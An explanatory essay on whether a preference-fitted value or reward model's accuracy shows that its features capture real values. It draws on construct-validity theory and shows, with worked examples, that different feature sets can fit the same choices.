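# Does fitting human preferences validate the concepts a value model uses?

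## What is a value model, and what does it mean for one to fit preferences?

A value model is a statistical model that predicts which of two options people will prefer. It scores each option on properties that people might care about, such as honesty, fairness or the years of life a treatment would add, combines those scores into a total, and picks the option with the higher total. Medical ethicists have used such models to study who should get a scarce kidney. AI companies use them on a much larger scale to train chat assistants to give answers that people like.

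When one of these models predicts well, its builders often conclude that it uses the right properties. They might conclude, for example, that people care about honesty and give it about as much weight as the model does. They may be right, but this is a different claim from saying that the model predicts well, and "predicts well" also needs explaining.

### From choices to scores

Value models are fitted to preference data, which are records of which of two or more options people chose. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) describes the format that AI developers use, which consists of a prompt, two candidate responses, and a label for the response the person preferred. The label usually comes without a reason, and it can only reveal a preference about something that differs between the two responses. If both responses are equally polite in every pair, the data can't show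 whether people prefer politeness.

A value feature is a property of an option that the model treats as counting for or against it. Each feature has a weight, a number for how much it counts. The list of option A's feature scores is φ(A), and the list of weights is w. A's total, w·φ(A), is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight.

To get from totals to a prediction, most builders use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

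P(A over B) = σ(w·φ(A) − w·φ(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal totals give a probability of one half. The more A's total exceeds the other total, the closer the probability gets to 1.

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant for its opinion of a weak poem, and a model scores the replies on two features, kindness and candour, with weights 1.0 and 0.5. Response A is gentle and a little evasive, and scores 2 for kindness and 1 for candour. Response B is blunter, and scores 1 for kindness and 2 for candour. A's total is 1.0 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and B's is 1.0 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0. The difference is 0.5, and σ(0.5) = 0.62, so the model predicts that people will pick A about 62 times in 100.

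The prediction depends only on the difference between the two totals. Adding ten points to both leaves it at 0.62, which is why the deep-learning textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same model in terms of odds. The logarithm of the odds of choosing A is the sum, over all features, of each feature's weight times the gap between A and B on that feature. In the poem example, kindness contributes +1.0 and candour −0.5.

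The weights normally come from the data. A computer searches for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the total penalty, where the penalty for each choice is −log P and P is the probability the model gave to that choice. In the example above, the penalty is 0.47 if the person picks A and 0.97 if they pick B. If most people in the data pick the blunter reply, the search raises the weight on candour and lowers the weight on kindness until the total penalty stops falling. Statisticians call this procedure logistic regression.

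### Where the features come from

The formula works with any list of features, but the list has to come from outside the formula. There are three common ways to supply it.

The oldest method is to choose the features by hand. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 100 people which patient attributes a kidney-allocation policy ought to consider. They kept the three most popular categories and turned them into age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (rare or frequent) and other health problems (none, or skin cancer in remission). These gave eight possible patients, and 289 new participants judged all 28 pairs. Eighteen answers in the first survey listed dependents, such as children, as something that ought to count, but that category was not among the top three, so no weight in the model could reflect it. Keswani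 and colleagues later described kidney patients by eight features, including the number of child dependents.

An algorithm can also extract the features from the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examines whether people like a chat assistant to use stored memories of them. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to their own past queries, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. A language model then proposed ten properties that might explain the choices in each batch of ten labelled comparisons. Five batches gave about fifty proposals, and a further pass merged the duplicates, leaving twelve features in one run. Logistic regression supplied the weights. Movva and colleagues instead find the features first, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes each pair of texts by a few active features. A language model then names each feature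 from examples. Because each name is a guess about what the feature tracks, they test it against fresh pairs and discard it if it fails.

The features can also stay implicit. A reward model is a neural network that learns from preference data to score an AI system's outputs. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to build one, which is to replace a large language model's output layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that produces a single number. Training still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but no one writes down φ. The network's internal computations serve as the features instead. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the training method of that name, OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early and much-copied case, on about 33,000 prompts and then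 adjusted the language model to produce answers with high rewards. A reward model's implicit features therefore affect what the assistant learns to write, as well as the model's predictions.

### Measuring the fit

A model with enough adjustable parameters can memorise the choices it was trained on, so builders test it on comparisons they kept out of training. Held-out accuracy is the share of these comparisons for which the model picks the option people chose. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses a fairly strict version of this test, splitting the data by participant so that every person in the test set is new to the model. Its model reaches 72.8%, while always guessing "the answer without memories" would score 55.0%.

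Accuracy depends only on which option gets the higher total. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the size of the gap has no effect. A model that gives A a 51% chance and a model that gives A a 99% chance score the same when the person picks A. Accuracy is still the main measure used to evaluate reward models.

A second common measure is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that the model's P(A over B) is higher for a randomly chosen pair in which the person chose response A than for a randomly chosen pair in which the person chose response B. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. Movva and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.672 for their extracted features across the preference data sets they studied, compared with 0.766 for a reward model with implicit features. They calculate that their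 short, readable list of features recovers about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance.

### Why nobody scores 100%

An accuracy of 72.8% is better than it sounds, because even a perfect model could not predict every choice. In the poem example, if people choose the gentle reply 62% of the time, a model with exactly the correct features and weights will still be wrong about that pair 38% of the time.

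Part of the shortfall comes from people disagreeing with one another. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two data sets in which several annotators judged the same pairs of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in one set and 24% in the other, even after the researchers excluded cases where everyone was close to indifferent. Most of the disagreement came from causes other than carelessness, such as different tastes in answer length or prompts that could reasonably be read in two ways. When four annotators split three to one, a model that gives one answer per pair can agree with at most three of them.

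People also sometimes answer the same question differently at different times. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave the same people the same kidney dilemmas in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants hardly ever changed their answers to cases on which nearly everyone agreed, but they changed them about 10–18% of the time on controversial cases. Keswani and colleagues found a range of 6–20% with over 400 participants, and more switching when each patient had some advantage over the other. A modeller would learn the most about the weights from those cases.

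Some of these answers may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research in which respondents answered questions they had no opinion on, to avoid seeming ignorant or unhelpful. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the paper's data on AI harms flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. A model that predicted the original verdicts perfectly would therefore have fit a fair amount of noise.

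A model's score means little without an estimate of the ceiling, the highest score it could reach, and that ceiling is hard to estimate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated some of their judgements after three days. Where they had first called one response "much better", they picked the same side again 73.9% of the time. The model, trained and tested only on clear preferences of that sort, scored 72.8%. This doesn't show that the model is near its ceiling, because the same repeat rate is consistent with different ceilings. Suppose that on every pair a person favours one response with probability q and decides afresh each time. The two answers then match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.739 when q is about 0.85, so a model that always named the favoured response would be right about 85% of the time. If people are instead certain about some pairs and choose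 at random on the rest, the best possible score is about 74%. The 73.9% is also a rough estimate, since it comes from 46 comparisons. A model that applies one set of weights to everybody will also lose some accuracy because people differ, so its ceiling is probably lower than 85%.

The choice of ceiling changes the verdict a good deal. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), a paper in economics, proposes reporting fit as the share of the achievable improvement that a model delivers. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) gives the formula:

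completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

The memory study has a baseline error of 45.0% and a model error of 27.2%, so the model's completeness is 94% if the accuracy ceiling is 73.9%, and about 60% if it is 85%. The economists define "best achievable error" as the lowest error that any model could reach *using the same measured features*. A model can therefore be fully complete in this sense while its list of features leaves out something people care about a great deal.

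### The inference from fit to features

With these pieces in place, the step from "predicts well" to "has the right features" looks like this:

1. The model predicts new choices well.
2. A model with the wrong features would not predict new choices well.
3. So the model's features are the right ones.

Researchers do treat a model's fit to preferences as evidence for its concepts, with varying caution. Movva and colleagues cite accurate prediction, agreement with annotators' own written explanations, and a review by outside researchers as validation that their features capture meaningful preferences. They add in a footnote that the features may not cause anyone's choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is less cautious and concludes from the weights in its fitted model that both presentation and the appropriate use of memories drive people's preferences. The two largest weights in that model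 are on the number of headings and the relative length of the answer, which few people would list among their values.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. Held-out data can settle Premise 1 reasonably well, allowing for the ceiling. The argument depends mainly on Premise 2, which no test of a single model can establish, because it is a claim about all the other models that someone might have built with different features. One study gives some reason to be wary of it. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, had a language model compare texts in pairs and built a list of readable features from the differences it named. On debates from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, a model using features found this way predicted persuasion about as accurately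 as established methods did. Someone who had built only one of these models could have cited much the same accuracy in its favour.

"Right" also has several possible meanings. It might mean that people had these properties in mind when they chose, or that changing them would have changed the choice. It might mean that the number labelled "candour" measures candour and not, for example, bluntness of tone. Or it might mean that an AI system or a hospital ought to serve these values, which is a moral claim rather than a claim about people's past choices. Which features count as "wrong" in premise 2 depends on the meaning, and the premise is far more plausible under some meanings than others.

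## What would make the features the right ones?

Suppose a company builds a value model for its chat assistant and labels one of its features "honesty". A language model reads each reply and scores it for honesty from 0 to 10. The feature gets a large positive weight, and the value model picks the preferred reply in 72% of held-out pairs. Then an engineer reads the replies with the highest honesty scores and finds that they share a confident tone. The low-scoring replies are full of "I think" and "probably", including on questions with no settled answer, where hedging is honest.

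Suppose also that people were choosing complete answers and didn't care about tone. In this data, the confident replies tended to be the complete ones.

Someone who calls the honesty feature "right" could be making any of four claims:

1. The feature predicts people's choices. This is true, and the model would be less accurate without it.
2. The feature is what people responded to. This is false. If someone rewrote a reply to sound surer and left its content alone, people would choose as they did before.
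3. The feature measures honesty. This is false too, because the score follows tone.
4. The feature ought to count. Few people would say so once they knew what it was, since an assistant that sounds sure when it is wrong does harm.

There are other ways for some of these claims to be true while others are false. If people had in fact liked the confident tone, the feature would have captured what they responded to but had the wrong name. Even if a feature measures flattery very well and people respond to flattery, it doesn't follow that an assistant should flatter them. A feature could also measure honesty very well and still fail to predict people's preferences, because readers often can't tell which of two replies is honest.

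### Predicting an outcome and measuring a concept

Psychologists have long asked whether a score measures what its name refers to. They can't observe attributes such as anxiety or intelligence directly, so they infer them from things they can observe, and they call such attributes constructs. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguished two relevant ways of checking a test.

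In criterion-oriented validation, the investigator gives people a test, records the outcome of interest (the criterion) and computes the correlation between the two. Criterion validity is the degree to which a measure predicts the chosen outcome. For example, an employer may have no interest in how well applicants handle blocks, but will use a block test if the scores predict good work.

Construct validation starts when someone says what the score means. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. As a prediction, this finding is complete, and it would be odd to ask for another interpretation when nobody has offered a first. But once someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, rival interpretations matter. Perhaps it measures academic ambition, in which case a threat to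 the students' finances ought to give different results. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but have almost no relation to social class or career aims. These findings fit the anxiety interpretation fairly well and the ambition interpretation poorly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory together support interpreting a measure as a measure of the named construct.

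If a feature helps predict which reply people pick, that is only a correlation, like the one with sweating. The claim that people prefer honest replies needs the same sort of further evidence as the claim about anxiety.

For some value features, a builder can find a better criterion. Anyone can check a score for the number of headings by counting the headings, and a hospital has records of a patient's age. Honesty has no such record. A builder could ask experts to rate replies for honesty and see whether the scores agree, but the ratings need checking too. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist whose ratings serve as the criterion for a test of "compulsive rigidity". The psychiatrist rates one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The test looks at whether patients count the dots when they copy a drawing, and that may be no worse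 a sample of rigid behaviour than straightening a blotter. An expert who marks a reply as dishonest because it sounds slick is in much the same position as the psychiatrist. When no single criterion is good enough to define the quality, the builder has to combine several imperfect kinds of evidence, and needs a theory of how they should fit together.

### A small network for honesty

Cronbach and Meehl call that theory a nomological network, a set of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. The laws can be rough and statistical, but at least some of them have to involve observations, or nobody could find out that the network was wrong.

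A small network for honesty might look like the table below. Here, a reply is honest to the extent that it doesn't lead readers to believe something its writer thinks is false, including about how sure the writer is. The writers are assumed to be human, to keep the example simple. Each row gives one link in the network, the result to expect if the score measures honesty, and the result to expect if it tracks a confident tone.

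| Link | If the score measures honesty | If the score tracks confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Among writers who are guessing, those who admit it score higher | Those who admit it score lower |
| Deception | Scores fall when researchers ask writers to mislead the reader | Scores hold steady if the writers still sound sure |
| Audience | Writers who change their answer to suit the reader's opinions score lower | Changing the answer makes no difference |
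| Accuracy | True replies score somewhat higher on average, but sincere mistakes score well | True replies score higher only if writers sound surer when they are right |
| Preference | Readers tend to choose the higher-scoring reply | Readers tend to choose the higher-scoring reply |

Only the last row can be tested directly with preference data, and the two readings lead to the same prediction there. Testing the other rows would require new data, and some would require an experiment.

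Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour than to many about similar kinds. Passing the tests in the guessing, deception and audience rows would therefore support a score more than passing three similar tests. Even so, Cronbach and Meehl write that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'". A failed prediction is also ambiguous. If scores didn't fall when researchers asked writers to mislead, the score might not measure honesty, the theory might be wrong, or the writers might have ignored the instruction.

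A network also makes the builder say which concept the label refers to. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" for open assault while the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the other that it doesn't. "Honesty" is ambiguous in the same way. Some people call a reply honest if every sentence in it is true, while others think a reply made of true sentences can be dishonest because of what it leaves out. A reader who sees only the one-word label can't tell which meaning the builder had in mind, and so can't judge whether the feature measures it.

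### Agreeing with the right things, and not with the wrong ones

Suppose the builder now collects a second set of honesty scores that agrees with the first. This is encouraging, but the agreement might not come from honesty. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, ask for two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent methods of measuring the same construct. Discriminant evidence is the absence of strong agreement with measures of other constructs. They want both because every score reflects the method of measurement as well as the trait, so two scores can agree simply because they came from the same questionnaire or the same judge. To separate the effects of trait and method, an investigator has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

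One of their examples uses data on schoolchildren that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, in which honesty was measured by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. The two honesty scores correlated at only 0.12. The word-association score for honesty correlated slightly better with classmates' ratings of poise (0.16), but both correlations are too close to zero to suggest that the test measures poise. Meanwhile, the classmates' honesty ratings correlated at 0.78 with their ratings of "school drive", almost as high as the honesty ratings' reliability, or consistency as a measure, of 0.80. The children seem to have formed a general opinion of each classmate and recorded it under several headings. Someone who saw only that the honesty ratings had a reliability of 0.80 would have had no reason to suspect this.

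A value model can easily have the same problem. Suppose one language model scores each reply for honesty, helpfulness and clarity. If replies that score high on one tend to score high on the others, all three scores may reflect a single general impression. As a second method, judges who know what evidence the writer had could score the same replies. Say the language model's honesty scores correlate at 0.35 with the judges' honesty scores and at 0.60 with their confidence scores. The two methods agree somewhat on honesty, but the feature matches confidence more closely, so the builder should change its label.

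Movva and colleagues do some of this checking when they test their feature names on fresh pairs, which is a form of convergent evidence. For discriminant evidence, they would also need to show that a rival name, such as "confident tone" instead of "honesty", fits the same feature less well.

Correlations like these can also put rough limits on how much of a score reflects what it is supposed to measure. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a creativity test that correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, where creativity is defined as independent of knowledge. At least 16% of the test's reliable variation is then unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that draws on creativity, a tentative lower limit is 36%, so creativity accounts for between 36% and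 84% of the variation. For the honesty feature, suppose the builder has chosen replies in which confidence and honesty are unrelated. The correlation of 0.60 with confidence then means that at least 36% of the feature's reliable variation is irrelevant, and the correlation of 0.35 with the judges' honesty scores gives a lower limit of about 12%. Honesty would account for between 12% and 64% of the variation. Reporting that range is more informative than calling the feature "validated", although the range is wide and its lower limit is shaky, because the two honesty scores might share some irrelevant ingredient.

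### Scores that are too narrow or too broad

Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two ways a score can go wrong. Messick worked mainly on educational tests, but he applies his principles to any systematic scoring, including scores for objects such as works of art, so they can reasonably be applied to a chat assistant's replies.

A score suffers from construct underrepresentation when it leaves out important parts of the construct. An honesty feature that counts false statements but ignores misleading omissions is too narrow. The health feature in the kidney study by Freedman and colleagues is probably too narrow as well, if read as a measure of general health. Its weight is informative about skin cancer in remission, but inferring how much people think health should matter would take a further argument.

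The opposite fault is construct-irrelevant variance, where things outside the construct affect the score. Messick separates cases where something irrelevant lowers a score from cases where it raises one. A maths test with wordy questions gives unfairly low marks to people who read poorly. In the same way, the honesty feature gives unfairly low scores to writers who habitually hedge. It might also give undeserved points to a reply that opens with "to be completely transparent", whatever comes next.

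Contamination of this sort can improve a model's predictions. Messick notes that if the job a test is meant to predict also requires reading, wordy questions help the prediction, and the reading component becomes a fault only when someone interprets the score as knowledge of the subject. Similarly, the confident tone in the honesty feature correlates with people's choices, so it raises held-out accuracy. A builder who keeps adjusting the scoring instructions to raise accuracy may therefore be making a mediocre measure of honesty worse.

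It isn't always obvious what counts as irrelevant. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of a broader "mathematical power". Tone is similarly hard to classify. On the definition used in the table, a writer who sounds surer than the evidence allows is being somewhat dishonest, so a good honesty score should respond to tone in those cases, but in the opposite direction from the feature in the example. Messick would also count the social consequences of using a score towards its validity, which raises the separate question of what ought to count.

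### Does honesty have to cause the score?

In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden propose a much shorter test. A measure is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They think validity theory had become too concerned with meaning and correlation. They treat a score's validity as a fact about the world, and the networks and correlation tables as ways of finding out whether the score is valid.

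Thunder and lightning show why a correlation isn't enough. Lightning that looks brighter tends to come with louder thunder, because both depend on the size of the electrical discharge and how far away it is. A sound meter could therefore predict the brightness of a flash quite well, even though it measures only sound. In the chat example, the common cause could be the writer's knowledge of the subject. Writers who know a lot give complete answers, which people choose, and they also sound sure of themselves, which raises the "honesty" score. The score would then correlate with people's choices even though honesty affects neither.

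For a value model, the first condition is that replies differ in honesty. That seems a safe assumption for human writers but less so for a chat assistant, because honesty depends on how a statement relates to what its author believes, and people disagree about whether a language model believes anything. If it doesn't, its replies can be accurate or inaccurate but not honest or dishonest, so no score can measure their honesty. A builder who takes that view should relabel the feature "accuracy" and validate it as a measure of accuracy.

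The second condition is that differences in honesty cause differences in the score. A scorer that sees only the text can meet this condition only through traces that honesty leaves in the wording. A lie and a sincere mistake can be identical word for word, and the scorer must then give them the same score. The traces might be enough over many replies, but the builder has to show that they exist. This condition is also separate from the claim that people responded to honesty, because honesty could affect their choices without affecting the score, or the reverse.

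The causal account has an advantage over the network, because a network as loose as the one in the table may not single out one attribute. A score for a writer's general scrupulousness might pass most of the rows, but it would be odd to conclude that scrupulousness and honesty are the same thing. However, a score can meet both conditions of the causal definition even if it mostly follows tone and honesty has only a small effect on it. A builder would still want to know how much of the score is due to honesty, and the correlations and Messick's two faults remain useful for that.

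This account does not apply to some features. If a company defines "quality" as the average of its scores for accuracy, clarity and completeness, no separate attribute of quality causes the average. Quality here is an index, like a cost-of-living index, and the sensible question is whether the company chose good components.

### How often psychologists finish the job

This is a lot of work for one feature, and psychologists themselves seldom do it. Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that few researchers have followed the 1955 recommendations, although many cite them. Papers often report that a scale is reliable and stop there. Reliability is necessary, but a researcher could measure hair length very reliably and learn nothing about intelligence. Schimmack's example of this neglect is Rosenberg's ten-item self-esteem scale from 1965, which was still the most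 widely used measure of self-esteem even though nobody had quantified its construct validity.

Drawing on studies that compare several methods, Schimmack reports that only about 30% to 50% of the variance in rating scales reflects the intended construct. In one study, mothers, fathers and teachers rated children on two symptoms of attention deficit disorder, how well they listened and how organised they were. The two parents' ratings of listening correlated at 0.56, but the father's rating of listening correlated almost as highly, at 0.49, with the mother's rating of organisation. When the researchers modelled all the ratings together, allowing for measurement error, the correlation between listening and being organised was 0.99, so the raters were apparently reporting the same thing on both items.

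Schimmack thinks it takes at least three independent methods to quantify validity. With two, a correlation of 0.4 could mean that both are mediocre or that one is good and the other poor. A value model that gets all its feature scores from a single language model has one method. The validity theorist Michael Kane, whom Schimmack quotes, considers the full programme unrealistic in most areas because the theories are too weak to support it. Schimmack replies that industrial psychologists have estimated validity with fairly rudimentary theories. Their estimates were below 50%, so even a rough attempt can reveal a problem. Builders of value models could make rough attempts too, and the modest results in psychology are a reason to expect that some of their labels would turn out to have low validity.

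### What accuracy on preferences contributes

Held-out accuracy is criterion evidence, with people's choices as the criterion. It supports the claim that the features predict those choices, which is enough for some purposes.

Fit to preferences also has a place within construct validation. Messick counts correlations with a criterion as evidence for what a score means, provided that they make sense given what the score is supposed to measure and what the criterion reflects. People choose between replies for a mixture of reasons, and honesty can affect their choices only if they notice it. So an honesty score should predict choices fairly well on questions where readers can spot a misleading answer, and less well where they can't check. If it predicts equally well on both, the high accuracy is a reason to doubt the label. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about intelligence tests for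 children. Test makers look for items on which older children do better, but an item that correlated at 0.95 with age would be suspect.

Builders can also learn from a failure to predict. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a scale of attitudes towards the church, which its makers checked by comparing churchgoers with non-churchgoers. The scale wasn't meant to measure attendance, but if the two groups had scored the same, there would have been strong reason to doubt it. Similarly, if an honesty score has no relation to people's choices even where they can check the facts, either the score is poor or people don't much mind being misled, and it would be worth finding out which.

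The weights need validating too. When a builder reports that people give honesty a weight of 0.8, the number is meant to measure how much people care about honesty, which is an attribute of the people, not the replies. Validating it therefore requires a separate network of predictions. For instance, people with larger weights on honesty should be more annoyed when they discover that an assistant misled them. The weights can't be validated this way if the replies' honesty scores actually measure tone.

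A measure can start from a crude criterion and eventually outgrow it, which Cronbach and Meehl call the "bootstraps" effect. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot. Later, they found that observers agreed better about the mercury than about the feeling, that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and that a theory of moving particles explained why. By then, when a thermometer disagreed with someone's hand, people attributed the mismatch to the hand. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale was also valued at first because it tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils, and psychologists later came to trust it over the teachers. Preferences could likewise serve as a first criterion for value features, one that builders later learn to correct. But people came to trust the thermometer over their hands because of evidence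 that had nothing to do with how hot things felt. A feature supported only by its accuracy on preference data is in the same position as Binet's scale when its only support was agreement with teachers.

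## Why can different features fit the same choices equally well?

We can infer from a good fit that a model has the right features only if a model with the wrong features would predict badly. This assumption can fail in two ways. Some feature sets give identical predictions for every possible pair of options, so no record of choices could distinguish them. Others give slightly different predictions, but the difference is too small to detect in a data set of ordinary size.

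### Two models that never disagree

In the poem example, A scores 2 for kindness and 1 for candour, B scores 1 and 2, and weights of 1.0 and 0.5 give them totals of 2.5 and 2.0. Now suppose a second builder uses two other features. "Sum" is kindness plus candour, and "difference" is kindness minus candour. Both replies have a sum of 3, while A's difference is 1 and B's is −1. If the second builder's weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the totals are:

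A: 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5

B: 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−1) = 2.0

These are the same totals as before, so the second model also predicts that people will pick A 62% of the time. The two models give every other reply the same total too, because for a reply with kindness k and candour c, 0.75(k + c) + 0.25(k − c) = 1.0k + 0.5c.

The general proof takes one line. As before, φ is an option's list of feature scores and w is the list of weights. Choose any square matrix M that has an inverse. M is a recipe for mixing the old features into the same number of new ones, and having an inverse means that someone could undo the mixing. The new features are Mφ. Give them the weights M⁻ᵀw, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M's inverse. Then:

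(M⁻ᵀw)·(Mφ) = wᵀM⁻¹Mφ = wᵀφ = w·φ

Every option keeps its total, so the predicted probabilities, accuracy and AUC stay the same on any data set. In the example, the rows of M are (1, 1) and (1, −1), but infinitely many other matrices would work. Feature sets related in this way are equivalent, meaning that with suitable weights they give identical predictions for every possible comparison.

The mixing has to be reversible. A model that used only "sum" would give A and B the same total and predict an even split, which wouldn't match the data. A good fit can therefore rule out feature sets that lose information about what people respond to, but it can't show how to divide that information into separate features.

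In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) start from a neural network's internal description of each response, a long list of numbers, and learn a few directions in it that everyone shares. Each person has a separate weight on each direction. The researchers prove that mixing the directions and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves their model's fit unchanged, so the data determine the rewards but not the individual directions. They therefore interpret only the combined direction, which no mixing can alter. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a similar design and suggests that each learned feature can be read as a criterion people use. But those features are learned from rankings alone, and a mixture of them would fit the rankings equally well, so this interpretation needs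 evidence beyond the rankings.

### Why the choice between equivalent features matters

Someone who only wants predictions can use either model. But builders also use features to explain choices and to change what a system rewards, and for those uses the choice of features matters. The table shows what happens to the prediction about the two replies if a company decides that one feature shouldn't count and deletes it.

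| Feature deleted | A's total | B's total | P(A over B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.62 |
| Candour | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Kindness | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| "Difference" | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.50 |
| "Sum" | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.62 |

Before the deletion, the two models made the same predictions. Afterwards, the first predicts 0.73 or 0.38, depending on which feature is deleted, and the second predicts 0.50 or 0.62. The explanations for A's win also differ. In the first model, A wins because its extra kindness outweighs B's extra candour. In the second, the replies score equally on the more heavily weighted feature, so A wins on the other feature.

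The models do agree about changes to the replies themselves. If someone rewrites A to be one point kinder and equally candid, its total rises by 1.0 in the first model. In the second, "sum" and "difference" both rise by one point, which also adds 1.0 (0.75 + 0.25). So the company gets the same forecast from both models about the effect of editing the text, but different answers about what it would mean to stop valuing something.

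The sum and difference of kindness and candour can be given everyday names, even though they may look like mathematical tricks. A reply that is both kind and candid could reasonably be called constructive, and one that is kinder than it is candid could be called diplomatic. To a builder who started with constructiveness and diplomacy, kindness would seem the artificial feature, since it equals half of their total. The algebra doesn't make either pair more basic. This is a small, exact case of what philosophers call underdetermination, where the evidence doesn't decide between rival theories.

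### Two models that almost never disagree

Most rival features aren't exact mixtures of one another. In the earlier example of the mislabelled honesty score, people were choosing complete replies, and the score followed a confident tone. Let X be completeness and Z be confident tone. Suppose that people choose the reply X favours 80% of the time, and that Z favours the same reply as X in 95% of pairs. A model that uses X is 80% accurate. A model that uses Z is right when it agrees with X and people follow X, and also when it disagrees with X and people go against X. If people follow X equally often in both kinds of pair, its accuracy is:

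0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77

With 200 held-out pairs, the models disagree on about 10. They are both right or both wrong on the other 190, so those pairs can't help rank them. Most likely, X is right on about 8 of the 10 and Z on about 2. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss, and ten tosses split 8 to 2 or more unevenly, in either direction, with probability 112/1024, or about 0.11. That isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level. X would have to be right on at least nine of the ten, which has only about a 38% chance of happening, so a builder will miss a real difference more often than find it. With 400 pairs, the expected split is 16 to 4, which is significant (p = 0.012). More data of the same kind can therefore eventually separate these two models, but no amount would separate equivalent feature sets.

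The builder could put both features in one model and let the data set the weights, but separating the two weights would still depend mostly on the same ten pairs. Suppose the reply a feature favours always scores one point higher on that feature. Where X and Z agree, the log odds that people pick the favoured reply equal the sum of the two weights. Where they disagree, the log odds that people follow X equal X's weight minus Z's. With the expected results, the estimated sum from the 190 pairs is 1.39, give or take about 0.36, and the estimated difference from the ten pairs is 1.39, give or take about 1.55. Z's true weight is zero, but these results would fit any value from roughly −0.8 to 0.8.

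Sometimes the proxy will predict people's choices better than the feature they care about. Completeness is harder to score than tone, because the scorer has to know what a full answer would contain. If the completeness scores identify the more complete reply in only 90% of pairs, and the errors are unrelated to people's choices, the accuracy of the X model falls to 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74, below the 0.77 for confident tone. A builder who keeps whichever feature predicts better would then discard completeness.

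### Rashomon sets

Computer scientists call a group of near-best models a Rashomon set. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trace the name to the statistician Leo Breiman, who took it from a Japanese film that tells the story of a murder from four points of view. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define it as follows. Let F be a class of models, L̂(f) the error of model f on the data, f̂ the model with the lowest error, and θ a margin that the analyst chooses. The Rashomon set is:

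{ f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

If the best model has an error of 20% and θ is four percentage points, the set contains every model in the class with an error of up to 24%. The models based on completeness (20%) and confident tone (23%) both belong to it.

Rudin and colleagues give an example from credit scoring, where models use 23 facts about a person's credit history to predict whether they will default on a loan. Seven kinds of model were between 69.7% and 73.8% accurate. The researchers tested what four of these models relied on by scrambling the values of one feature at a time and measuring how much the model's error rose. Scrambling an external estimate of the borrower's risk raised the error of one model (boosted trees) by 18%, but that of logistic regression by only 2%. Scrambling a measure of how heavily people were using their revolving credit raised the error of logistic regression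 by 23%, but did not raise the error of the most accurate of the seven models. An analyst who had fitted just one of these models might have reported with confidence that credit use matters a great deal, or that it doesn't matter, depending on the model.

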